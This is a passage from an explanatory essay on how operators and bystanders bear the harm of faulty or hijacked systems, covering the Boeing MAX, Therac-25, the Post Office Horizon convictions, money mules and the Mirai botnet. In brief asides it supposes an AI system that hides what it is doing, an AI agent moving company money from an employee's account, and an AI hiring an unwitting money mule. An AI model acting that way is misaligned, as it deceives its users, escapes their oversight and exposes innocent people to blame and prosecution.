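Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, in most countries for about 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings differ widely. It activates only once for each high reading, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots now need less skill to survive a faulty sensor. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

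American prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to postpone the case in return for a $2.5 billion settlement. A jury acquitted one of the technical pilots in 2022. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected a plea deal in 2024. In November 2025 the judge dropped the case at the Justice Department's request, though he disagreed with the department's decision, as Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

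The civil cases have gone further towards assigning responsibility. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that in August 2026 the widow of a UN worker killed in the Ethiopia crash heard Boeing accept full responsibility for it in a public courtroom for the first time. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the same flight.

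### When training helps

Pilots practise for an engine failure on take-off, and the practice works well. They know it can happen, the instruments show it clearly, and a twin-engine airliner can climb on the remaining engine while they deal with it. Training is most useful against a fault with these three features: the maker has disclosed it, the operator can see it, and it develops slowly enough to correct. The last condition can be written as

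time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Training mainly shortens the middle two. Clear alarms shorten the first, and the design of the machine largely determines the time on the right.

| Case | Did the operator know of the fault? | What could the operator see? | Was there time to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler, 1986 | No | A low dose and "Malfunction 54" | No, because the overdose took less than a second |
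| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | No | A moving trim wheel, among other alarms | Yes, and the crew landed |
| Lion Air 610 | No | The same | Yes, but the crew did not identify the cause |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Boeing had told the airline | The same | Very little, close to the ground and at high speed |

The crew on 28 October worked out what to do from the movement of the trim wheel, without having been told about MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to a faulty sensor, but this did not prevent the crash in Ethiopia. Reading a bulletin is poor preparation for carrying out the procedure at low altitude with the control column shaking, and MAX crews had no simulator course in which to practise it.

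The Therac-25 also had a hazard that operators could manage once they knew about it. After the 1987 overdose, AECL told them to look at the turntable before turning on the beam. This check could work because the turntable was visible and the beam stayed off until they pressed the key. They still could not have reacted to an overdose once it had begun.

People who use AI can likewise learn to handle some of its faults. Developers warn that chatbots invent references, for example, so a lawyer can look up every case before filing a document. Training protects users much less from an AI system that hides what it is doing or acts faster than they can follow. Asking the user to approve each action helps only if the request describes the action accurately and the user has time to read it. A user who approves 40 harmless requests a day will probably approve the next one without checking it, much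 as the Tyler operator continued treatment after Malfunction 54.

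## Sub-postmasters convicted because of errors in the Horizon software

British sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract. From 1999 the Post Office, which the government owns, moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When sub-postmasters had problems with it, they usually had only a telephone helpline, while the radiotherapy operator in Tyler had a physicist to help her. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to calculate how much money the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the difference was called a shortfall.

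### How a bug produced a shortfall

A Horizon bug that came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded one delivery of cash four times. The Post Office sends cash to branches in sealed pouches. A user scanned the barcode on a pouch containing £8,000 and pressed Enter, which should have added £8,000 to the branch's recorded cash and closed the screen. The screen stayed open, so the user pressed Enter again, and each press added another £8,000. After four presses Horizon had recorded £32,000. The branch had received only £8,000, so its accounts showed a £24,000 shortfall, although nobody had lost or taken anything.

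Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicates of this kind over five years, at 88 branches. Two entries for one pouch are fairly easy to spot, so the Post Office or the branch had already corrected 108 of them. Other bugs were harder to see. Coyne (2019), the computing expert for a group of sub-postmasters who sued the Post Office, found in Fujitsu's fault records that some defects had gone undetected for long periods. The Post Office often learned of a bug only when a sub-postmaster reported a problem, and it suspended some investigations because sub-postmasters were not reporting shortfalls. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) covers both the original Horizon and the online version that replaced it in 2010.

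### Contracts, audits and prosecutions

Sub-postmasters had good reasons to keep quiet. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated this as covering almost any shortfall they could not explain. At the end of each accounting period, they also had to declare that their cash matched Horizon's figure before the branch could continue trading normally. Many paid the difference out of their savings, which made the accounts balance and hid the bug. Others hoped that the money would turn up and signed a false declaration, which is the crime of false accounting.

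Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and her accounts showed shortfalls from the start. She borrowed from relatives to cover them and signed accounts that she knew did not balance. In January 2008 auditors counted her cash and found about £74,000 less than Horizon's figure. An audit like this compares the cash with the software's figure, so it cannot show whether money is missing or the software is wrong. The Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting. She admitted the false accounting but denied taking any money. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. She was eight weeks pregnant when the judge later sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

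Organisations in England and Wales can bring their own prosecutions, so the Post Office employed the investigators, claimed to be the victim and decided whom to charge. It also used theft charges as leverage. Its investigator reported finding no evidence that Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, had stolen anything. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay more than £36,000. After Misra's trial, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would dissuade other defendants from blaming Horizon. The verdict may well have done so, which would have meant fewer reports of bugs.

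The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, or more than 50 a year, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, or about 8 a year. The Post Office itself prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, and public prosecutors brought other cases. The obvious explanations for the rise were that the new software was producing false shortfalls or that it was exposing thefts that paper accounts had missed. The Post Office acted on the theft explanation without properly checking whether the software was at fault.

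### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission. The commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office had supported the change. Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that it may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not.

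The presumption's role in the scandal is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody cited the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. The old rule, since repealed, might not have saved the defendants either. Fujitsu's witness statements often included a standard paragraph, modelled on that rule, declaring that the system had been operating properly at all material times. A court that accepted this paragraph without question would have reached the same verdict under either rule.

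Fujitsu held the most important records defendants needed to challenge such a statement, including detailed transaction logs and a separate list of known errors. Experts on both sides of the later lawsuit agreed that sub-postmasters could not identify some causes of shortfalls from the reports available in their branches. The Post Office could request the logs, but its contract with Fujitsu capped routine requests each year, and the Post Office often prosecuted without the logs. When Misra's expert asked for more data and for records of known errors, the Post Office resisted.

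Days before Misra's trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a Fujitsu report on a bug in the new online version of Horizon. If a user pressed "Cancel" at a certain point in the end-of-period routine, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's accounts but remained in the Post Office's central ones. According to notes from a meeting about the bug, it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Misra's defence never saw the report. The bug could not have caused her shortfall, because her branch had used the older version, but the report would have helped her challenge the claim that Horizon was reliable.

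Even the detailed logs could be misleading. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, looked into a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, where Horizon had automatically reversed a payment after a connection failed. The standard extract from the logs made it look as though the sub-postmaster had reversed it himself.

### Remote access to branch accounts

The Post Office insisted for years that nobody outside a branch could alter its transactions, and repeated this to the BBC in 2015. But the 2010 meeting notes had listed having Fujitsu change the branch's figures directly as one possible remedy for the "Cancel" bug, and acknowledged that this might raise questions about tampering. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that staff there could get into branch accounts and had done so.

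Roll later gave evidence for the 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, who sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court (2019) that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust and that bugs in both versions could cause shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Some of its insertions had looked like the sub-postmaster's own work, and a log with such entries is worse for an innocent defendant than no log.

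### Quashed convictions and slow compensation

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Misra and Hamilton. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss that the accused had to disprove. The Post Office's lawyers had known of the problem for years. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified against Misra and others had failed to mention bugs he knew about. Most of the people already convicted were not told. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining Horizon convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, and Scotland passed a similar law soon afterwards.

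A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that the inquiry found at least 13 deaths by suicide that may have been connected to the scandal. It also describes bankruptcies and broken families. More than 10,000 people are seeking compensation, about ten times the number prosecuted. Most of them never went before a criminal court, and many lost money because the Post Office held them to their contracts.

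The 2019 lawsuit ended in a settlement of about £57 million, but legal and funding costs took roughly 80% of it, leaving about £20,000 per claimant. The government has since paid far more through several schemes. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the compensation process as slow and adversarial, and mainly blames the Post Office's approach rather than its lawyers. The inquiry recommended free legal advice for claimants and payments to close relatives, according to STV News' *At least 13 postmasters may have taken their own lives*. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in the largest scheme by the end of the year, and asked Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, 2026).

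The inquiry has taken longer to settle who was responsible. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (ObiterJ, 2025) explains that the inquiry must give people a chance to respond before it can publish criticism of them. In July 2026 the inquiry's website still led with the first volume, on suffering and compensation. Other cases also remain open. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters and had not finished reviewing those cases. Fewer than 30 known convictions from the 1990s involve Capture, an earlier accounting program on floppy disks. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

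### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Computer evidence appears in so many trials that requiring proof that every device is reliable could overwhelm the courts. But the proposed boundary is awkward because a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result.

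In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a clause that would abolish the presumption. If computer evidence was open to reasonable challenge, courts would admit it only if satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, telling the House of Lords that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their courts still function. He had met the minister and thought she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the clause.

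The committee that writes those rules met ten days later. Neither the minutes of that meeting (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026)) nor those of its June meeting (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026)) mention computer evidence. In June the committee agreed that its rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible. If the same limit applies to computer records, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more but could not abolish the presumption.

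### Access to logs when real fraud is possible

Some sub-postmasters did steal, and the Post Office needed a way to prove it. A rule that let every defendant escape by blaming the computer would be a gift to thieves. But the shortfall alone was weak evidence of theft, even if Horizon usually worked. Among branches with large unexplained shortfalls, the share due to theft is

t / (t + b)

where t is the number that theft causes in a year and b is the number that bugs cause. Suppose there are 14,000 branches and bugs badly distort the accounts of one in 200 each year, so b = 70. If t = 8, roughly the yearly number of convictions before Horizon, theft explains about 10% of the shortfalls. Many thefts presumably went undetected, but even if t were 80, the share would be only 53%. These numbers are invented, apart from the 8. They show why it proved little to tell Misra's jury, as the prosecution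 did, that thousands of branches used Horizon successfully. On these assumptions 99.5% of branches would have no serious trouble in a given year, and most of the people under suspicion could still be innocent.

Prosecutors can prove theft without Horizon's data by using bank records, witnesses or cash found where it should not be. The Court of Appeal rejected three of the 42 appeals it heard in March 2021 because Horizon's data had not been essential to those convictions. A complete log can also expose a thief who falsely blames a bug. When Parliament quashed the other convictions together, it accepted that some guilty people would benefit, because reviewing each case would have taken years. Better records and earlier disclosure would have left fewer cases to review.

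A defendant should therefore get the logs before having to show that anything is wrong with the system. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's record. She also raised the errors of AI systems. If an AI agent with access to an employee's account moves company money, the employee may need the developer's logs to show who started the transfer. Those logs would have to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. The employee would also need the developer's list of known faults.

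## Money mules who do not know they are laundering money

A money mule moves money for criminals, usually by receiving it in a personal bank account and sending it on. Horizon showed thefts that had never happened, but a mule's bank records show real transfers of stolen money. The mule may not know that the money was stolen. Unlike the owner of a hijacked computer, who does not have to do anything, a deceived mule carries out each step in person and thinks of it as a job or a favour.

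### From the job advert to the empty account

Fraudsters use mules because a transfer into their own accounts would identify them. FDIC-OIG, the watchdog for the agency that insures American bank deposits, describes recruiters who offer job seekers convenient remote work as a "payments processor". Others pose as a romantic partner online and eventually ask for help with a transfer. The recruiter asks the mule to use an existing account or open one "in their true name", as the U.S. Department of Justice puts it, and may let the mule keep part of the money.

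In an invented example, a student takes a home-based job with a company that says it has no British bank account yet. Meanwhile, a retired teacher gets a call from someone who claims to work for her bank and says her savings are in danger and she must move them to a "safe account". She sends £5,000 to the student's account. The student keeps £250 as wages and forwards £4,750 to a "supplier", who is another mule. After a few more transfers, someone withdraws the money as cash or converts it into cryptocurrency. By the time the teacher rings her real bank, only £250 is left in the student's account.

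Money leaves mule accounts quickly. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank during eight weeks of 2024. Lloyds funded the research. About 28% of the money paid into these accounts left within 15 minutes, and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% was still there a day later. Faster Payments, the British system for instant transfers, carried 57% of the outgoing money. Nearly a fifth was spent by debit card, and a tenth was withdrawn as cash.

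The mule can lose a lot too. IC3's *Money Mules*, a leaflet from the FBI's internet crime centre, lists personal liability for the money, a damaged credit score and difficulty opening another account. Criminals may threaten mules who try to stop. They also ask recruits for copies of their identity documents, as an employer would, and can use accounts opened in the mule's name for other scams.

### Unwitting, witting and complicit mules

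The FBI divides mules into three groups. Unwitting mules believe the job or romance is real. Witting mules ignore warning signs and may keep opening accounts after bank staff warn them. Complicit mules know they are helping criminals, and some recruit others. According to IC3, witting mules generally start out unwitting, so a victim can become an accomplice within months.

Nobody knows how many mules there are. The European Money Mule Action, an annual police operation that Europol supports, identified 18,351 in 2021, according to the European Banking Federation (2021). The federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) gives 8,755 for that year, and its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* gives 10,759 for 2023. These figures count the people that police and banks found during a few weeks or months of effort, and the total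 number of mules probably did not halve in a year and then rise again.

British figures have a similar weakness. Banks report mule accounts to the National Fraud Database, run by the non-profit Cifas. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) counts more than 13,000 muling cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57% of them. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the increase to better detection and a new filing category for mules. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* notes that Cifas recorded a 17% fall in mule filings in early 2025, while mule accounts were apparently multiplying.

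None of these totals separates mules who were deceived from those who knew what they were doing, and Lloyds has described its own mules in ways that are hard to reconcile. In a statement that NoCash republished, the bank said many mule accounts were unused accounts that their owners had sold to criminals. People who sell a bank account to a stranger can hardly think it will be used legitimately. Yet Credit Connect's *Money mule numbers surge among over-40s* reports the bank's view that the people recruited are "almost always unaware" of the crime. Older recruits may be easier to deceive than to bribe, which would explain some of the difference.

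### Two honest customers and an absent criminal

The student in the example would easily pass a bank's identity check because her passport is genuine, her face matches it and she has no criminal record. A fraudster abroad or, conceivably, an AI system that has hired her directs the payments without ever contacting the bank.

Banks often checked the account holder's identity long before the crime. About 60% of the mule accounts that Westmore and Owen studied were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. Criminals seem to prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks, because an extra few hundred pounds attracts less attention in an account with years of ordinary use. Lloyds found that criminals rarely opened mule accounts with fake documents, so a stricter passport check would catch only a few of these accounts.

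The same thing happens at the other end of the transfer, where the teacher instructs her bank to make the payment. Banks call this an authorised push payment (APP). She will supply any password, fingerprint or phone code the bank asks for, because she wants the payment to go through. Authentication guards against a thief who impersonates her, so it doesn't stop a caller who pretends to be from her bank. British banks also compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, but the caller can get round this by giving her the student's real name and a story to explain it.

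Each bank therefore knows exactly who its customer is, and both customers are honest. British consumers lost £460 million to APP scams in 2023.

### Patterns, delays and tracing

Since identity reveals so little, banks watch how accounts are used. An account used for two years to receive a student loan and pay rent looks odd when £5,000 arrives from a stranger and most of it leaves ten minutes later. For Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), 23 banks and payment firms described what they had done about scams since April 2023. They most often mentioned tools bought from outside suppliers and better monitoring of their own data.

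Some banks also hold risky payments while specialist staff ring the customer and try to persuade them that they are being scammed, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". A one-day delay at the student's bank would have left most of the teacher's money recoverable. But a delay helps only if the victim realises quickly, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, which is longer than any bank can hold a payment.

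Tracing follows the money from one bank to the next. The student's bank can see that £4,750 left but not where it went afterwards. Mastercard's *The rise of the mule* (2019) describes a system the company sells, which starts from a confirmed fraud and follows each later transfer across banks, even when criminals split the sum. To build it, Mastercard mapped two years of Faster Payments between nearly 100 million accounts. One customer's report led to an account four transfers from the victim, and from there to a ring of more than 70 active accounts.

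Banks still recover little money, getting back 16% of the value of reimbursable claims in the year from October 2024, according to Frontier Economics. Sharing data between firms in real time could help, but some respondents questioned how much smaller firms would benefit, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

Mules are rare, so even an accurate test can flag far more innocent customers than guilty accounts. Let π be the share of accounts that belong to mules, s the share of mule accounts that the test flags, and f the share of ordinary accounts that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged account really is a mule's is

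sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Real figures can give a rough idea of π. FCA's *Proceeds of fraud*, from Britain's financial regulator, says that firms reported more than 39,000 mule-linked accounts in 2022. Suppose there are 40,000 among 100 million accounts, or one in 2,500. The error rates here are invented, because Mastercard reports only that "a notable percentage" of the accounts under investigation proved to be mules'. If the test flags 90% of mule accounts, it finds 36,000 of them in every row of this table:

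| Ordinary accounts flagged by mistake | Innocent customers flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a mule's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,600 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 99,960 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 9,996 | 78% |

A test that correctly clears 99% of ordinary customers would still flag about 28 of them for every mule. The true number of mules is surely higher than the reported number, but even if it were four times as high, 87% of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. Some of the mules the test caught would not know they were laundering money.

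Tracing helps because it lets the bank test only the accounts that received money from a confirmed scam. Suppose one in five of these accounts belongs to a mule, and the rest belong to shops, landlords and other people with a good reason to be paid. An account flagged by the 1% test then has about a 96% chance of being a mule's. In practice the chance would be lower, because an innocent person who receives scam money and spends it looks more like a mule than the average customer does.

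A bank's response to a flag should depend on how likely the customer is to be innocent. When 28 of every 29 flagged customers are innocent, a phone call or a short delay is reasonable, but closing the account is not.

### Making both banks pay

Until 2024, a British bank had little financial reason to look for mules among its customers. Under a voluntary code, many banks refunded customers who fell for scams, but the bank that received the money generally paid nothing. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund an eligible victim, normally within five business days, and the receiving bank has had to pay half. In the example, the teacher gets back £5,000 and each bank pays £2,500.

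Banks can deduct up to £100 from the refund and need not pay more than £85,000 per claim. They can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The rule does not cover international payments or transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in eligible claims during the rule's first 18 months, a total of £316 million. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned, also counted ineligible losses and found that the share refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that variation.

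The value of APP scams also fell, by about 21% (£73 million a year) between 2023 and the rule's first year. This estimate counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is a poor measure of investment fraud. There is no comparison group because the rule applied to every firm at once, but the pattern of the fall suggests that the rule mattered. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so the rule probably does not explain the whole difference.

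Some of the fraud may have shifted to international APP scams, which the rule does not cover. Losses to these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after the banks' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, even after allowing for scams that victims have not yet reported. The evaluators still think the benefit is positive, because they expect fraud would have grown without the rule.

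Banks have long objected that refunds make customers careless. The regulator sees no sign of this, and points out that banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This figure is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of care, while others rejected none.

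Better evidence comes from a January 2025 survey, in which only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed. People who don't know about the refund can't become careless because of it. The objection may become stronger as more people learn about the rule, especially for small purchases from unfamiliar sellers, where buyers may already suspect that something is wrong. It applies much less to the teacher, who believed she was protecting her savings.

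The rule also leaves out the companies whose services fraudsters use to find their victims. Online platforms pay none of the refunds, although 70% of APP frauds in 2024 began on them, according to trade figures that Westmore and Owen cite.

### How to treat a mule who was deceived

The refund goes to the teacher, and the student may lose her bank account. If her bank reports her to the National Fraud Database, it will normally file the case as misuse by the genuine account holder. That record can stay there for six years and make it hard for her to get another account, a loan or a phone contract.

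These penalties deter people who are thinking of selling their accounts, and a bank can't simply believe everyone who claims to have been tricked. But they cannot deter someone who thinks she has found a job. They also discourage mules from coming forward. Suppose that a mule begins to suspect the truth, that her bank would catch her with probability q if she kept quiet, and that being caught would cost her C. If she cares only about the penalty, she will report herself when

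cost of reporting < q × C

If the bank would close her account and file the same marker whether she reports herself or is caught, keeping quiet has the lower expected penalty unless she is certain to be caught. If her chance of being caught is 60%, reporting is the better choice only when its penalty is less than 60% of the penalty for being caught.

Official warnings can make this worse. IC3 urges mules to stop, keep their records and contact their bank and the police, but it also says they face prison, a fine or community service "even if unwitting". The IRS (2024), the American tax agency, warned that unwitting participants face the same consequences as witting ones. This seems overstated, since the main American money-laundering offence applies only if the defendant knew the money came from crime. A frightened student is unlikely to look that up. Sub-postmasters hid their shortfalls out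 of much the same fear, so the Post Office learned less about its software.

The British refund rule may also push banks to close accounts too readily. Suppose each mule account costs the receiving bank £2,500 and losing an innocent customer costs it £50 in profit. The bank then saves money by closing a flagged account whenever the chance that it belongs to a mule is above about 2%. In the first row of the table that chance is 3.5%, so a bank would save money by closing every flagged account, because innocent customers would bear most of the harm. Frontier Economics found limited evidence of wider harm to customers so far, but it looked mainly at obstacles to making payments.

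It would be fairer to freeze the suspicious money at once and decide about the customer later. A first-time mule who hands over the recruiter's messages could keep a basic account with a daily limit on transfers and no fraud marker. If she keeps moving money after a clear warning, the bank has good evidence that she now knows what she is doing. Some complicit mules would exploit this once, but the transfer limit would make their accounts much less useful to criminals, and the messages could lead investigators to the recruiter. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British banks, already orders banks to remove markers when they can't show that the customer knowingly took part. But customers have to find out about the marker first, and many do so only when another bank turns them away. Banks often can't explain why they closed an account, because British law forbids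 them to tip off a suspect in a way that could harm an investigation.

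## Botnets and the owners of hijacked devices

A botnet is a network of devices infected with malicious software (malware) that lets someone other than their owners control them remotely. Many large botnets now consist of household gadgets such as security cameras, routers and television boxes. Unlike a money mule, the owner of a hijacked camera contributes just by leaving it plugged in.

### How Mirai spread

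Mirai is malware that appeared in August 2016. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Infected devices contacted random addresses to find new devices to infect, so they often reached the monitored ones, and a quirk in their messages identified them as Mirai's. Most of the infected devices were routers, security cameras and digital video recorders.

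Makers often gave every unit of a model the same factory password. Few owners changed it, and on some models they couldn't. When an infected device found another that might accept a login, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If the second device still used one of those pairs, a single visit succeeded about one time in six (10/62). After ten visits, the chance of infection was about 83%. Each newly infected device then joined the search for others.

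Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and soon controlled between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November 2016, after new versions began to exploit a flaw in some routers that was unrelated to passwords.

On 21 October 2016, the operators of one Mirai botnet launched a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many devices send a service more traffic than it can handle. Their target was Dyn, a company that translated website names into the numerical addresses browsers use to find them. The attack disrupted sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Dyn supplied a list of about 107,000 addresses that had sent attack traffic, and 71% of them matched devices that Antonakakis and colleagues had seen spreading Mirai. The researchers think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as Sony's PlayStation network and disrupted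 Dyn's other customers by accident.

### Why owners did nothing

An infected camera kept filming, so its owner might not notice the infection. While searching for other devices to infect, most infected devices sent less than about 250 bytes a second, a tiny fraction of what a video stream uses. Attacks used more data, but not necessarily enough for an owner to notice. In September 2016, an attack on Krebs on Security, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reached 623 gigabits a second. If 200,000 devices took part, each sent an average of about 3 megabits a second, which is less than streaming a high-definition film uses but could have slowed a poor connection. Most cameras have no screen to display a warning, and nobody had a list of owners to contact.

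Even an owner who knew about the infection had little reason to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack by 100,000 devices costs its victims $10 million, and that cleaning a device takes its owner an hour, worth $20. Cleaning every device would take $2 million worth of time and prevent $10 million of damage. But each owner would give up an hour and get nothing back, because the damage falls on Dyn and the people who use its customers' websites. An owner who cleaned one camera anyway would make the attack only 0.001% smaller.

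### The quarantine experiment

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested ways to get owners to clean up infected devices. Working with a European internet provider that had several million customers, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups between November 2017 and April 2018. One group received an email explaining what to do. Another received the same advice and was quarantined, which meant that the provider blocked all but 41 websites and redirected customers' browsers to a page about the infection. The permitted sites included webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. The third group, a control, heard nothing for 14 days.

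In the notice, the provider told customers, "You probably have not noticed anything yet," and said it could not tell which of their devices was infected. It asked them to change the passwords on their connected devices, restart the devices and reset the router. Customers could leave quarantine at once by filling in a form describing the steps they had taken, but they lost this option if the provider quarantined them repeatedly.

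| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine with notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Quarantine worked better than doing nothing, by 18 percentage points, but the groups were small and the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Email had no detectable effect. When the researchers later interviewed 16 of the emailed customers, only eight remembered receiving the message and six remembered reading it.

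The most surprising result is that the control group recovered too. Without that comparison, a provider that emailed its customers and saw 77% of them recover would have thought the emails a great success. The control group recovered partly because Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so anyone who switched off an infected recorder for the night unknowingly removed the malware. Only 58% of the provider's business customers recovered; they also received no notice, and they probably left more equipment running.

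However, restarting a device does not fix its weak password. In the researchers' laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices picked up Mirai again after a restart. The fastest took an average of two minutes and the slowest 47. Yet among 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only five showed signs of infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

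Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine reported running a virus scanner on their computer, which cannot remove an infection from a camera. But about 40% mentioned unplugging a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. Customers who felt confident about computer security were no more likely to succeed than others. A course in computer security would probably have added little, since the quarantined customers already had a strong reason to act and a crude remedy was enough.

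### Why internet providers rarely use quarantine

Internet providers are well placed to act because they know which customer is using an address. About 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed worldwide belonged to consumer broadband networks. Some providers seem to have acted against Mirai early. Telefónica's network in Colombia had more infected devices than any other, and the number fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017.

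But quarantine costs the provider money, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who received only an email. Some quarantined customers who ran small businesses from home lost income. Six of the 137 customers whom the provider quarantined before or during the experiment threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues found that only a fraction of providers used quarantine, and suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. The similar refund rule for British banks seems to have reduced fraud.

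Providers have more reason to protect equipment they supply themselves. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* points out that many hijacked devices are the providers' own routers. When a version of Mirai attacked Deutsche Telekom's routers in November 2016 and caused an outage, the company fixed them quickly through automatic updates, and its customers had to do very little.

### Security laws for makers

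The maker can prevent an infection before there is an owner to warn. Since 29 April 2024, the United Kingdom has required makers of consumer connected devices to give each device its own default password or have the buyer set one. Makers must also tell people how to report security flaws and how long the device will receive security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

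This rule would have stopped the original Mirai from infecting new devices, but not the version that exploited a flaw in routers. It also does not protect cameras that are already installed. Antonakakis and colleagues had recommended random default passwords as a first step, but expected attackers to turn to software flaws.

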